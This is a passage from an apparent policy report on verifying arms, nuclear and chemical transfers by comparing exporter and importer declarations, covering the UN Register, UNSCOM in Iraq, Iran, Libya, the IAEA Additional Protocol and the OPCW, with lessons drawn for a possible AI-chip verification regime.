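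Wezeman agrees that the 90% figure is plausible. Nine of the ten largest exporters reported for 2017, and those nine accounted for 86% of exports of major arms over the previous five years. But he also estimates that importers' reports cover substantially less than half of the trade. If both estimates are right, at least 40% of the world's arms trade, and most of the trade covered by the 90% figure, appears in the Register only in exporters' reports.

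The estimate may be too high even as a measure of coverage, because it seems to rest on which countries report, and a country can report while leaving out a large sale. Russia delivered up to 15 fighters and up to 15 attack helicopters to Egypt in 2017, as its own presidential office announced, but omitted them from its report to the Register, and Egypt filed no report. The United States reported the first 18 of 36 attack helicopters for South Korea in 2016 but omitted the other 18 the next year, when South Korea did not report.

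One-sided reports may be the most useful part of the Register for a verifier. In 2017, 153 of the 306 export lines concerned countries that had not reported, and some gave the first public information about a transfer. Exporters also named 33 recipients that had filed a report, 15 of which had declared no imports. Some of these conflicts will turn out to involve museum pieces or weapons in transit, but each gives an inspector a specific question to ask a specific government.

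One such report did have an effect, but it took a hijacking and outside investigations. Ukraine reported deliveries of tanks, artillery and small arms to Kenya in 2007. In 2008 pirates seized a ship carrying more Ukrainian arms to Kenya, and journalists and arms specialists found that at least some of the weapons had gone on to South Sudan. According to *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022), governments used Ukraine's report in confidential talks, and it also informed a public debate in Kenya.

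SIPRI is more critical of the Register than UNODA, arguing that falling participation and poor data have undermined it as a way of building confidence. SIPRI has the stronger case on verification. The Register verifies very little, because nobody is responsible for checking exporter and importer declarations against each other, and doing so confirms only a quarter of comparable exports. UNODA's case is better if the aim is only to publish official figures, because many of them would not be public without the Register.

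### Fewer reports, more of them private

Between 85 and 99 states reported each year in the 1990s. The number peaked at 126 for 2001, by SIPRI's count, and stayed above 110 until 2006. (Wezeman's peak of 124 leaves out the Cook Islands and Niue.) For 2017, 48 states reported, a quarter of UN members. At the end of September 2022, the database held 41 reports for 2021, and participation seemed to be heading for the lowest in the Register's history.

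Much of the early fall in submissions came from states with nothing to report. The United Nations experts found that nil reports made up 53% of 113 submissions in 2007 but only 26% of 54 in 2015. Nil reports therefore fell from about 60 to 14, which accounts for more than three quarters of the drop, while reports containing data fell from about 53 to 40. Losing nil reports hardly affects how much of the arms trade the Register captures, but it leaves fewer declarations that an exporter's report could contradict.

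The largest arms importers often do not report to the Register, and only three of the top ten did so for 2017. In the 1990s most Arab League states stayed out because the Register did not cover weapons of mass destruction. China stopped reporting in 1998 because the United States had listed its own arms sales to Taiwan, though China later resumed. France avoided the dispute by leaving out its sales to Taiwan, which made up 62% of its arms exports in 1997. Taiwan is not a UN member, so the UN does not ask it for a report. A UN register of chips could hardly avoid the same dispute, given Taiwan's role in chip manufacturing.

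Many governments support the Register in principle but do not report to it. Of 163 states that voted for the General Assembly's resolution on the Register in 2011 or 2013, 69 filed no report from 2011 to 2015. A 2022 review attributed the lack of reporting to a shortage of staff to compile the data, the burden of reporting to several bodies, and the Register's weak connection to what many governments consider their main security problems.

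A legal duty to report helps somewhat. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, requires its members to report their arms exports and imports every year on a form almost identical to the Register's. By March 2019, 54 of the 89 states required to report on 2017 had done so (61%), compared with 25% for the Register. Eighteen of the 54 had sent nothing to the Register, even though they had already collected the data.

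Treaty members may, however, restrict their reports to other members. Two of the 54 reports in the first year were private. For 2021, 20 of 64 were private, leaving 44 public reports, slightly more than the Register's 41. Holtom and colleagues see this as part of a wider move away from public reporting. Treaty members can still use the private reports to compare exports with imports, but the researchers who do most of the comparing for the Register cannot see them. The treaty also lets states report authorised transfers instead of actual ones, and the value of weapons instead of their number, so two states' accurate reports of the same trade can have no figure in common.

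Participation looks higher when all the reporting systems are counted together. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar (2020), in *Reporting on Conventional Arms Transfers and Transfer Controls*, found that 74 or 75 states a year reported to at least one of the Register, the Arms Trade Treaty and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe between 2016 and 2018. Some states missing from the Register had therefore reported elsewhere. Treaty members can now allow their treaty reports to count for the Register as well. Eighteen did so for 2021, but 11 of those seemed to be in the Register already, so the change would add seven.

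## Iraq, Iran and Libya, 1991 to 2004: supplier records against false declarations

Nobody at the Register can make two governments explain why their reports differ. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had that power in Iraq. The Security Council created it after the 1991 Gulf War to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq had to declare its programmes in full, and UNSCOM could inspect sites, interview staff and ask other governments what their companies had sold. Iraq's declarations were false for years, so the case is the best available test of how useful supplier records are against false declarations.

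### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth media

Until July 1995 Iraq said it had never had a biological weapons programme, only a defensive research project with ten staff. Much of UNSCOM's case against this account concerned growth media, the nutrient mixtures used to grow bacteria. A weapons plant needs tonnes of growth media, far more than hospitals use to diagnose infections.

UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, wrote in its history *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003) that part of the evidence came from Iraq's former suppliers. Their information covered large purchases of growth media and specific types of equipment. JTA, a news agency, reported that UNSCOM had written to a handful of governments and that Israel had sent copies of documents on sales by Oxoid, a British company. If so, some sales records came from a third country's government or intelligence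 service rather than from the exporting state, and UNSCOM had to judge whether they were genuine.

UNSCOM set out its case in April 1995, in a report that the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) passed to the Security Council. By then Iraq acknowledged that a state purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of media in 1988, but said it was for hospital laboratories. The purchase did not look like a hospital order:

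| | Hospital use | The 1988 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Under 200 kg a year for the whole country | Nearly 39,000 kg |
| Packaging | 0.1 to 1 kg | Drums of 25 to 100 kg |
| Types of media | A wide range | A few types, suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum but not those hospitals used most |

At 200 kg a year, the 1988 purchase would have lasted 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed it for four or five.

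UNSCOM found 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes unaccounted for. Iraq claimed that the 17 tonnes had gone to hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. Hospitals in areas without riots had received none. Iraq produced documents to support the story, then conceded that it had "recreated" them.

Iraq also called the size of the order a one-off mistake. A single year's import record could not have disproved that, but UNSCOM had information on further purchases in 1989 and 1990, and inside Iraq it found large packages from additional deliveries. The health ministry also kept buying media in small quantities through its own import office. In one case it bought a few kilograms only months after the purchasing agency had imported more than two tonnes of the same products.

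Suppliers also knew about orders that would not have appeared in import statistics. Iraq denied trying to buy anthrax strains suited to weapons, but the potential supplier confirmed the attempt. Iraq also denied ordering a special air filtration system for the laboratories at Al Hakam, supposedly an animal-feed plant, but a potential supplier contradicted the denial. Vendors' records of refused chip orders could be similarly useful because they would show what a government or company was trying to obtain.

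Supplier records were less reliable about where goods went inside Iraq. When Iraq bought a fermenter for Al Hakam, it falsified the end-user certificate, the buyer's written statement of who will use the goods and where. The certificate named another site under different management. The seller's files would have correctly shown that the fermenter went to Iraq, which is enough for a national total, but an inspector relying on them would have gone to the wrong site.

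### What Iraq admitted, and why

In May and June 1995 UNSCOM asked Iraq to explain the evidence. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced large quantities of two biological agents at Al Hakam, but it denied putting them into weapons. The United Nations' October *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) reports that Iraq then drafted a new declaration, and that UNSCOM strongly suspected Iraq had adjusted its figures for agent production and media consumption to use up the missing 17 tonnes. A state that knows the inspectors' total can write a false account to match it, which is a reason for inspectors to ask for a full declaration before revealing what the vendors have reported.

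On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, who had run much of Iraq's weapons work, left Baghdad for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq withdrew its new declaration and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It now declared at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, 8,500 litres of anthrax and 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, a poison from mould. UNSCOM did not accept this account as complete either.

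According to a US intelligence estimate quoted in *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, Iraq admitted to an offensive programme and 30,000 litres of agent only after UNSCOM confronted it with "irrefutable evidence of excessive growth media procurement". The UN chronology supports this account of the admission of a programme. However, the production figures that add up to about 30,000 litres came after Hussein Kamel's departure, as did the admission about weapons. Sanctions also influenced the timing. In May, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz had offered to address the biological issue if the inspectors declared the chemical, missile and nuclear files closed. The supplier evidence made Iraq's denial of any production very hard to sustain, but it probably would not have exposed the filled bombs and warheads by itself.

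It also did not settle how much agent Iraq had made. In January 1999 UNSCOM still could not draw up a material balance for the biological programme, because it had no firm figures for either side. Iraq said it had destroyed its biological weapons in secret in 1991, but it had few records to prove it. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found no stockpiles of biological weapons. The 17 tonnes had been poor evidence of what Iraq still possessed, although they were good evidence that its declaration was false. A chip inspector could similarly mistake a large residual for chips the declaring state still had, if that state had scrapped machines without keeping records.

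### Counting 819 missiles

UNSCOM got much further with Scud missiles. The supplier gave it data on deliveries, along with the serial numbers of engines and other components. UNSCOM called this information essential to its accounts, in the report that Türk and van Walsum (1999), in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives*, asked the Security Council to circulate. Iraq had imported 819 of the missiles, and the balance looked like this:

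| What happened to the missiles | Number | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980 to 1988 | 516 | Iraqi documents, with independent support for some firings |
| Used in tests, 1985 to 1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents, with independent support for some tests |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents, with independent support for nearly all firings |
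| Destroyed under UNSCOM supervision, 1991 | 48 | UNSCOM's own observation |
| Destroyed by Iraq alone, 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents, and engine remains from 83 missiles |
| Total | 819 | |

In 1997 UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 missiles had been "effectively accounted for". The other two are presumably the pair whose engines nobody found. But inspectors had watched the destruction or identified the remains of only 131 of the 817, or 16%. For the other 686, they relied on Iraqi documents, which independent sources partly supported.

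The fixed total of 819 imported missiles did make it harder to lie about individual entries, because any missile added to one row had to come out of another. In 1992 Iraq claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles on its own. By October 1995 UNSCOM's analysis and Iraq's admissions had reduced the number to 83, and it emerged that Iraq had inflated the figure to hide its production of Scud-type engines. The later balance used 85.

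Supplier records were no help with missiles Iraq had built itself. An Iraqi inventory listed seven such missiles as destroyed, but UNSCOM found no remains and had no foreign delivery record to check the claim against. The balance also assumed only one supplier. UNSCOM received numerous reports of Scuds from other countries but found no evidence to support any of these reports.

### Resolution 1051: notices from both sides

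Reconstructing old purchases was slow because UNSCOM had to write to the governments of former suppliers, and in January 1999 some still had not answered its questions about Iraq's procurement. Documents obtained in 1995 also showed at least $100 million of undeclared purchases for Iraq's main chemical weapons establishment, although Iraq had insisted that its list was complete.

The UN Security Council wanted future sales reported as they happened. It asked for a monitoring mechanism in October 1991 but did not approve one until March 1996, in resolution 1051. The delay was partly due to the list of dual-purpose items, which have both civilian and weapons uses. Governments on the sanctions committee wanted exact technical specifications before they agreed to report anything.

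Under the mechanism, a company planning to sell Iraq a listed item would tell its government, which would notify a joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA. Iraq would separately notify the unit of the same purchase. The United Nations (1995) described this as a way to provide timely information rather than an international licensing system, so the joint unit did not have to approve each sale. Governments also had to report attempts to evade the rules.

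The joint unit's staff in Baghdad would then inspect notified goods and their paperwork on arrival. They could tag equipment at its final site and add it to the inventory for later inspections. They could also make unannounced visits to border crossings or anywhere else they suspected undeclared goods. UNSCOM expected no more than 2,000 shipments in a normal year, few enough for a small office to follow up on each one.

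This design remedied two weaknesses of the Register. If an exporter reported a item that Iraq had not, inspectors would know what to look for and have the authority to look for it. A notice from Iraq alone would suggest that a company had bypassed its own government or that the government was not reporting. Because the notices came before or around delivery, inspectors would not have to search for goods that had disappeared years earlier.

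It is much harder to establish how well the mechanism worked. It was supposed to take over as the UN lifted general trade sanctions, but those stayed in force until 2003. Until then it applied only to listed items that the sanctions committee allowed as exceptions, so it never handled the normal trade UNSCOM had planned for. It also relied on inspections, which stopped in Iraq at the end of 1998 and did not resume until November 2002. The mechanism therefore operated with inspectors for less than three years, under conditions that gave illegal sellers a strong reason not to notify anyone. It remains a good model for paired reporting, but its short history cannot show what share of secret imports such a system would catch.

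### Iran's uranium from 1991

The IAEA uncovered Iran's secret 1991 uranium import with the supplier's help, but only after about twelve years. In February 2003 it asked Iran about the transfers. Iran then acknowledged receiving 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride, 400 kg of uranium tetrafluoride and 400 kg of uranium dioxide, none of which it had reported. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the supplier state had confirmed the transfers "only recently", after repeated enquiries. The report does not name the supplier, but Bellona, an environmental group, reported that Iran's nuclear chief, Gholam Reza Aghazadeh, had publicly said the uranium was Chinese.

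The IAEA's account gives no date for its first enquiry and mentions no report from the supplier before the late confirmation. If the supplier filed nothing in 1991, that would explain much of the delay, because without an exporter's report to match, the agency would have had no open case to raise with Iran.

The supplier may not have reported the shipment because it was small. Safeguards rules measure some quantities in effective kilograms, a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. For natural uranium, one effective kilogram is 10,000 kg. If the reported weights are those of the chemical compounds, the 1991 shipment contained about 1,330 kg of uranium. That is 0.13 effective kilograms, the figure Iran (2003) gave to the IAEA's board. Nuclear-weapon states report their exports under a voluntary arrangement with its own thresholds. A supplier applying a limit of one effective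 kilogram would have seen no need to report the shipment, though the IAEA did not give this as the reason.

Iran cited the same threshold to explain why it had not reported its import, arguing that its safeguards agreement required no report below one effective kilogram. The IAEA replied that the threshold applied only to advance notice, and that a state must report any import of uranium pure enough for fuel or enrichment, however small. Iran filed the missing report in April 2003.

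The supplier's confirmation was useful because inspectors could then examine the material. They found that one small cylinder of uranium hexafluoride was lighter than Iran had declared. Iran said that 1.9 kg of the gas had escaped through leaking valves on two cylinders. The IAEA examined the cylinders again in September, and later that year Iran admitted using the missing gas to test centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA had also asked why Iran had turned most of the tetrafluoride into uranium metal, which neither its existing nor its planned reactors needed.

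By then Iran had processed or used much of the shipment. It had made the metal in 2000, and it had used some of the dioxide in chemical experiments and irradiated small amounts in a research reactor. The discovery of its enrichment plant at Natanz owed more to an Iranian opposition group than to supplier records. The group revealed the site in 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed in Nuclear Reporting*.

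### Libya, where there was nothing to compare

In Iraq and Iran, inspectors could ask about a specific item from an identified supplier. For growth media and missiles, they also had totals covering several years, so Iraq could not dismiss one delivery as a mistake or move it into another year. Access was just as important, because it let UNSCOM count the media left in the warehouses and narrow its question from the 39 tonnes purchased to 17 tonnes. Similarly, the weight of a cylinder in Tehran mattered because inspectors could check it.

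Libya's secret nuclear programme offered no such starting point. Its main supplier was a network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had led his country's uranium enrichment work. The network used middlemen, front companies and workshops in several countries to sell centrifuges and related equipment. It also supplied uranium hexafluoride and a nuclear weapon design. The sellers did not intend to inform the IAEA, and Libya did not report its imports of nuclear material.

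Many of the goods would have gone unreported even if Libya had obeyed its safeguards agreement. Such agreements cover nuclear material and the facilities that handle it. The IAEA noted in its 2003 report on Iran that a workshop making centrifuge parts was not a facility that Iran had to declare. By then, some exporting governments had agreed to report sales of nuclear equipment, but they could report only the exports they knew about, and Khan's network hid the real customer.

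Libya's programme came to light through intelligence work, secret talks with the United States and Britain, and Libya's own decision in December 2003 to give it up. Inspectors could then trace purchases that no pair of exporter and importer reports had recorded. A chip smuggler could use the same method, buying through a front company in a third country. The vendor's books would show a real sale, but to the front company's country, not the chips' final destination. Adding up recorded sales to the destination would therefore miss these chips, but an inspector might still detect the diversion by checking whether the chips were where the front company said they were.

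## Nuclear equipment since 1993: export reports and confirmation on request

Libya's safeguards agreement did not require it to report imported centrifuge parts, but exporting governments had rules for such equipment. Under the NPT, they may sell specialised nuclear equipment to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material the equipment will process comes under safeguards. In the 1970s the main exporters drew up lists of the equipment covered by this rule, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Trigger List.

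Goodman and Stern note in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* that the exporters' first rules required assurances from the buyer's government but did not require anyone to notify the IAEA. Two governments could therefore discuss and approve a sale without the agency knowing.

### From a voluntary scheme to a legal duty

In the early 1990s inspectors discovered how heavily Iraq's secret nuclear programme had relied on foreign equipment. In February 1992 the IAEA's staff proposed that its Board of Governors, the member states that oversee the agency, require export reports, which the agency would verify. After the Board's discussion the staff dropped verification, and in June they proposed that every state report its exports and imports of certain equipment. The Board would not accept a universal duty to report either, but many of its members were willing to report voluntarily.

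The result was the Voluntary Reporting Scheme of February 1993. According to *Panel Discussion* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023), the Board encouraged states to report their exports of listed equipment but only invited willing states to report their imports.

According to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015), 37 states and the European Commission had committed to the scheme, but only six states reported on equipment in 2014. They were Liechtenstein and five states whose binding agreements with the IAEA could by then require export reports anyway: Denmark, Germany, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

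That binding agreement is the additional protocol, which a state adopts in addition to its safeguards agreement. The Board approved the standard text in May 1997. Article 2.a.(ix) of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) sets out the duties for equipment, which apply to the items in Annex II, such as reactor vessels, centrifuge parts and machines for cutting up spent fuel, and to some non-nuclear materials for reactors.

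| | Exporting state | Importing state |
|---|---|---|
| When it reports | Every quarter | Only if the IAEA asks |
| What it reports | Identity, quantity, location of intended use and date of each export | Confirmation of what the exporter reported |
| Deadline | 60 days after the quarter ends | 60 days after the request |
| Articles | 2.a.(ix)(a) and 3.d | 2.a.(ix)(b) and 3.g |

A machine that leaves port on 1 January may not appear in a report until 30 May.

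### Why the importer waits to be asked

The protocol does not explain this asymmetry, but its negotiators may have considered the question of who must report already settled. In 1992 the Board had declined to make import reports compulsory, and the 1993 scheme left them optional for equipment. The negotiators then adopted the scheme's equipment list with little debate.

This arrangement was also practical because members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group already licensed exports of these goods from almost the same list, so their officials had the records. Many importing states had no comparable system. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, said in 1997 that the protocol would oblige states to have some form of export control, if only to know which items were entering or leaving. Asking importers for confirmation only selectively spares most of them the work and lets the IAEA concentrate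 on imports it has questions about.

This saving makes unreported exports harder to detect. Article 2.a.(ix)(b) asks the importer to confirm information that the IAEA has already received from an exporter, so the importer has nothing to confirm if the exporter never reported the sale. Under transit matching, an import report can reveal a shipment that the exporter left out.

The importer's reply is also less independent than a report it files on its own. A request to confirm an export presumably includes the exporter's declaration, so a dishonest importing government can repeat the figure and concentrate on hiding what it did with the goods. Iraq seems to have done something similar when it made its account of growth media match the inspectors' total.

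### Do the purchases fit the programme?

IAEA analysts compare exports with imports across states' declarations. But they cannot draw up a balance for equipment like the one for nuclear material, because the protocol does not require states to declare how many pumps or centrifuge tubes they hold.

The IAEA uses the reports for a different purpose, which it calls consistency analysis, as part of its evaluation of each state. Analysts first review each source of information separately, then compare them, giving more weight to the reliable and detailed ones. Sevini and colleagues say the comparison may show that a state is buying or making more than its declared nuclear programme needs. A country that declares no enrichment but buys centrifuge tubes would need to explain the purchase, even if exporter and importer agree on the number of tubes.

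A country could make the equipment itself instead of importing it, so the protocol also requires states to declare the location and scale of 15 activities listed in Annex I. Most of these involve manufacturing items such as centrifuge tubes and reactor control rods.

Goodman and Stern, of the US State Department and Brookhaven National Laboratory, describe several uses for the equipment reports. If commercial trade data show a nuclear export that the exporting state has not declared, the IAEA has an inconsistency to resolve. Export dates also help analysts work out when an activity started or stopped, and some of these timelines have contradicted what the IAEA had been told. Goodman and Stern name no countries, so readers cannot judge how serious those contradictions were.

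The agency also runs a programme through which companies and states can volunteer information about suspicious attempts to buy equipment. This may be the closest nuclear precedent for vendors reporting chip orders directly to an inspectorate.

### One export, from report to inspection

Suppose countries A and B both have full protocols in force. B declares one fuel plant, which uses 1,000 kg of zirconium tubes a year to hold reactor fuel. A company in A sells B 3,000 kg of these tubes. Annex II covers them in quantities above 500 kg in 12 months.

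| Date | Step | Article |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | The tubes leave country A | |
| 30 May | A reports the export, on the last permitted day | 2.a.(ix)(a), 3.d |
| 1 July | The IAEA asks B to confirm the import | 2.a.(ix)(b) |
| 30 August | B confirms it and names a warehouse, again on the last permitted day | 2.a.(ix)(b), 3.g |
| 15 September | The IAEA asks why B bought so much | 2.c, 4.d |
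| 10 October | B says it bought three years' supply at a discount | 2.c |
| 20 October | The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' written notice of a visit, with its reasons | 4.b, 4.c |
| 21 October | Inspectors visit the warehouse | 4.a.(ii), 5.b, 6.c |
| 20 December | Last day for the IAEA to tell B what activities it carried out | 10.a |

The exporter's and importer's figures agree throughout. The question arises because 3,000 kg is three times what the declared plant uses in a year.

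B's explanation is plausible, and the IAEA could decide not to investigate further. Under Article 4, it may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it cannot visit the recipient of every reported export. It can request access to a location that an importer has named ("complementary access" in the protocol) only to resolve an inconsistency in the state's information or a question about whether that information is correct and complete. B has not said whether all the tubes are still in the warehouse, so such a question remains.

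At the warehouse, inspectors may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine production and shipping records. Article 6.c does not mention counting, although Article 6.b allows inspectors to count items of nuclear material at certain other locations. Inspectors at the warehouse could presumably estimate the number of tubes by looking, but data centre inspectors would want a clear right to count chips and read serial numbers.

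They find 2,200 kg. The shipping records show that the other 800 kg went to a fuel plant in country C in May. Nothing is missing and B's confirmation was correct, but its export declaration was incomplete. B should have reported the 800 kg export by 29 August because that amount exceeds the threshold.

The procedure would be harder to use if B had denied receiving the tubes. Article 5.b gives the IAEA access to a location that the importer identified in its confirmation, so if B denied the delivery, there would be no such location to visit. The IAEA could ask A to clarify its report, in case A had entered the wrong country. It could also choose a location in B for environmental sampling under Article 5.c, but inspectors may look around there and use their detectors only if the samples do not settle the question. Unused tubes have never held uranium, so samples might reveal little. By the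 protocol's wording, an importer that denies a delivery can therefore face a narrower inspection than one that admits it, unless the goods are at a site the IAEA may enter for another reason.

In this example, the inspectors arrive more than eight months after the shipment. The IAEA can act sooner under Article 4.d, which lets it request access before hearing an explanation if delay would defeat the purpose of the access. With chips, the training run that inspectors want to know about may take less than eight months.

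Such visits are uncommon. In 2014 the IAEA carried out 78 complementary accesses for all purposes, compared with 2,114 inspections. All 78 were in states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's nuclear material, and an additional protocol.

### What the reports leave out

Many states still have no protocol in force. At the end of 2014, 54 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no protocol, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Syria. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, later put the number at 45. By May 2023, 135 states without nuclear weapons had ratified one, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). About a quarter of states with comprehensive agreements remained without one, including a couple with substantial nuclear industries.

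A state without a protocol does not have to report equipment exports or confirm imports. The IAEA can still learn about that state's purchases if the seller's country has a protocol, which is one of the main advantages of relying on exporters. If neither country has one, the agency may receive no report.

Some protocols are also narrower than the model. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements are expected to accept all its measures, but the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and states with more limited agreements can choose among them. India, whose protocol took effect in July 2014, has one of these more limited agreements. A state with this choice could agree to report exports without agreeing to confirm imports or admit inspectors. The number of protocols therefore overstates how many countries accept the whole procedure.

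Even governments with the same duties read the list differently. Sevini and colleagues say that states sometimes leave out of their reports parts of larger plants, or a component that goes to a laboratory rather than a full-scale facility. Annex II is vague in places, such as on equipment for enclosing fuel in its metal casing. For graphite, which some reactors use to slow neutrons, a note leaves it to each exporting government to decide whether a shipment is for a reactor. Two governments could sell the same grade to the same buyer, and only one might report it.

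Quantity thresholds create another gap. An exporter has to report reactor-grade graphite only if it sends more than 30 tonnes to one country in 12 months. If the threshold applies to each exporter separately, as it seems to, a country could buy 25 tonnes from each of two exporters without either having to report. A chip regime could avoid this by adding up purchases across vendors before applying its threshold.

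The most obvious weakness is that the list is old. Annex II reproduces an edition of the Trigger List from April 1994, according to Goodman and Stern, or October 1995, according to Sevini and colleagues. Annex II has not changed since 1997, while the suppliers had reached the fourteenth revision of their own list by 2019.

Sevini and colleagues list ten additions to the Trigger List since Annex II was fixed in 1997. Four date from that same year, including heat exchangers and neutron detectors. Special valves for enrichment plants followed in 2007, and four more items in 2013. A government in the suppliers' group may therefore have to license the sale of an enrichment valve without having to report it to the IAEA. Annex II also leaves out technology (designs and know-how) and most dual-use equipment, although Iraq had relied on dual-use imports as well.

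### Whether to reopen the annexes

The drafters expected the lists to become outdated, so Article 16.b lets the Board amend them on the advice of a group of experts that any member state may join. Nobody has ever used this procedure, but an amendment would take effect four months after the Board made it, for every protocol at once, so states would keep working from the same lists.

The case for updating Annex II is strongest where it has fallen behind the Trigger List. Many exporting governments already license the newer items. Reporting them would therefore add little work and would let the IAEA see purchases it now misses. Small modular reactors and other new designs will probably widen the gap between the two lists.

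Adding dual-use goods would be more contentious. It could reveal more about a hidden programme, but governments would have to report many ordinary industrial sales to catch a few suspicious ones.

Opponents worry mainly about the negotiation and its consequences. Some governments fear having to change their national laws. Those outside the suppliers' group might also object to adopting a list they had no part in writing, and a working group that decides by consensus would let a few of them block it. In the previous attempt, in 2006, the IAEA's staff suggested a review to a committee that the Board had set up to strengthen safeguards. Mayhew (2022), in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, reports that the committee met six times and could not agree on a recommendation on any subject.

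The original negotiations also showed that a technical list can easily become political. Delegates disagreed over whether Annex I should cover the production of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in sophisticated nuclear weapons. The chair proposed adopting the items on which everyone agreed and adding others later, but tritium has still not been added.

The case for updating Annex II seems better than the case for leaving it alone, since none of this suggests that the newer items are irrelevant to safeguards. Getting started is difficult because member states and the IAEA's staff would each prefer the other to move first. Sevini and colleagues suggest informal talks among countries that hold the technology, with a formal working group only once support is clear.

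Goodman and Stern propose reviving the Voluntary Reporting Scheme with an up-to-date list, which the Board can amend separately, as it did in 1994 and 1996. The revived scheme would be a useful stopgap if the largest exporters took part, but the low number of equipment reports in 2014, only six, is discouraging.

Chip designs change faster than reactor parts, so an agreement that named particular models would soon miss the newest ones. Its drafters would do better to define chips by performance and let a technical body adjust the limits without waiting for every member to agree.

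### Results that outsiders cannot see

Published IAEA figures on the match rate for equipment reports, or on how often the agency asks importers for confirmation, are hard to find. Goodman and Stern say cross-checks have helped detect anomalies, but they do not say how many there were or how many turned out to be clerical errors.

Confidentiality explains some of this. Article 15 requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information, and to have rules for staff and procedures for breaches. Under Article 10, the IAEA tells the state concerned how it resolved a question but has no duty to tell the public or the exporting state. The agency's full report for 2014 is marked for restricted distribution, and the Board was asked to release only its opening sections.

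Publishing a worldwide match rate would not necessarily reveal a company's secrets. It might in some categories, because very few countries buy a machine for cutting up spent fuel in a given year, and a published discrepancy could point to one of them. But the IAEA could combine categories or publish an average over several years.

The protocol therefore offers designers of a chip regime a tested legal text, in which more than a hundred governments have agreed that an exporter's report can lead to questions and, in some circumstances, a visit. Its results are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many undeclared purchases the reports have exposed or how many honest importers have had to answer for an exporter's mistake. Chip vendors would probably demand similar secrecy for their customer lists. An agreement could grant it and still require the inspectorate to publish each year how many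 sales it compared, how many did not match and how many of those mismatches it resolved.

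## Scheduled chemicals since 1997: annual comparison and discrepancy letters

The OPCW publishes an annual count of how often exporters' and importers' reports of chemical transfers agree, which outsiders cannot tell for nuclear equipment. Exporter and importer disagree about roughly 70% of the transfers large enough to compare, and that share has hardly changed in recent years.

The reports come from members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in April 1997 and had 193 members at the end of 2024. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses, so members may still trade them if they declare the trade. When the exporter's and importer's figures conflict, staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) write to both governments, which nobody does for the UN Register.

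### Yearly totals by chemical and country

The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers those with few uses except as weapons, such as sarin and sulphur mustard. Schedule 2 consists mostly of weapon ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, including phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics.

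For 2023, the OPCW (2025) put transfers between members at about 569,311 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals and 9,336 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals. Members declared only 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals, which are subject to stricter rules.

By the end of March, each state declares the previous year's totals for every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical, and breaks its imports and exports down by partner country. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), states do not have to report individual shipments or companies in these declarations. A "transfer" in the OPCW's count is therefore presumably a whole year's trade in one chemical from one country to another, however many shipments that involved.

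Reporting only totals spares governments a great deal of paperwork but makes a mismatch harder to trace. The OPCW has the exporter's total and the importer's total but no list of the transfers that make up either, so its staff cannot search for a particular missing batch as nuclear accounting staff can.

States do not have to declare small amounts. The thresholds apply to a country's total for the year:

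| Chemicals | Declaration threshold |
|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent in Schedule 2, part A | 1 kg |
| Other chemicals in Schedule 2, part A | 100 kg |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes |

Once a country's total imports or exports of a chemical pass the threshold, it must list every trading partner, including those with which it traded less than the threshold. For those partners, it may enter "<30 tonnes", or the equivalent for the chemical, instead of the exact amount.

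### A tolerance measured in tonnes

Under the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form*, two states' declarations conflict only if they differ by more than the declaration threshold for that chemical. If one state declares 100 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and its partner declares 75, the OPCW does not treat the 25-tonne difference as a discrepancy.

A fixed tolerance in tonnes allows a smaller percentage difference for large flows than for small ones. If an exporter declares 5,000 tonnes and the importer declares 5,040, that counts as a discrepancy, although the figures are within 1% of each other. If the exporter declares 29 tonnes and the importer declares nothing, it doesn't. Wezeman's 25% tolerance for arms transfers would reverse both results, so the match rates of the two regimes are only loosely comparable.

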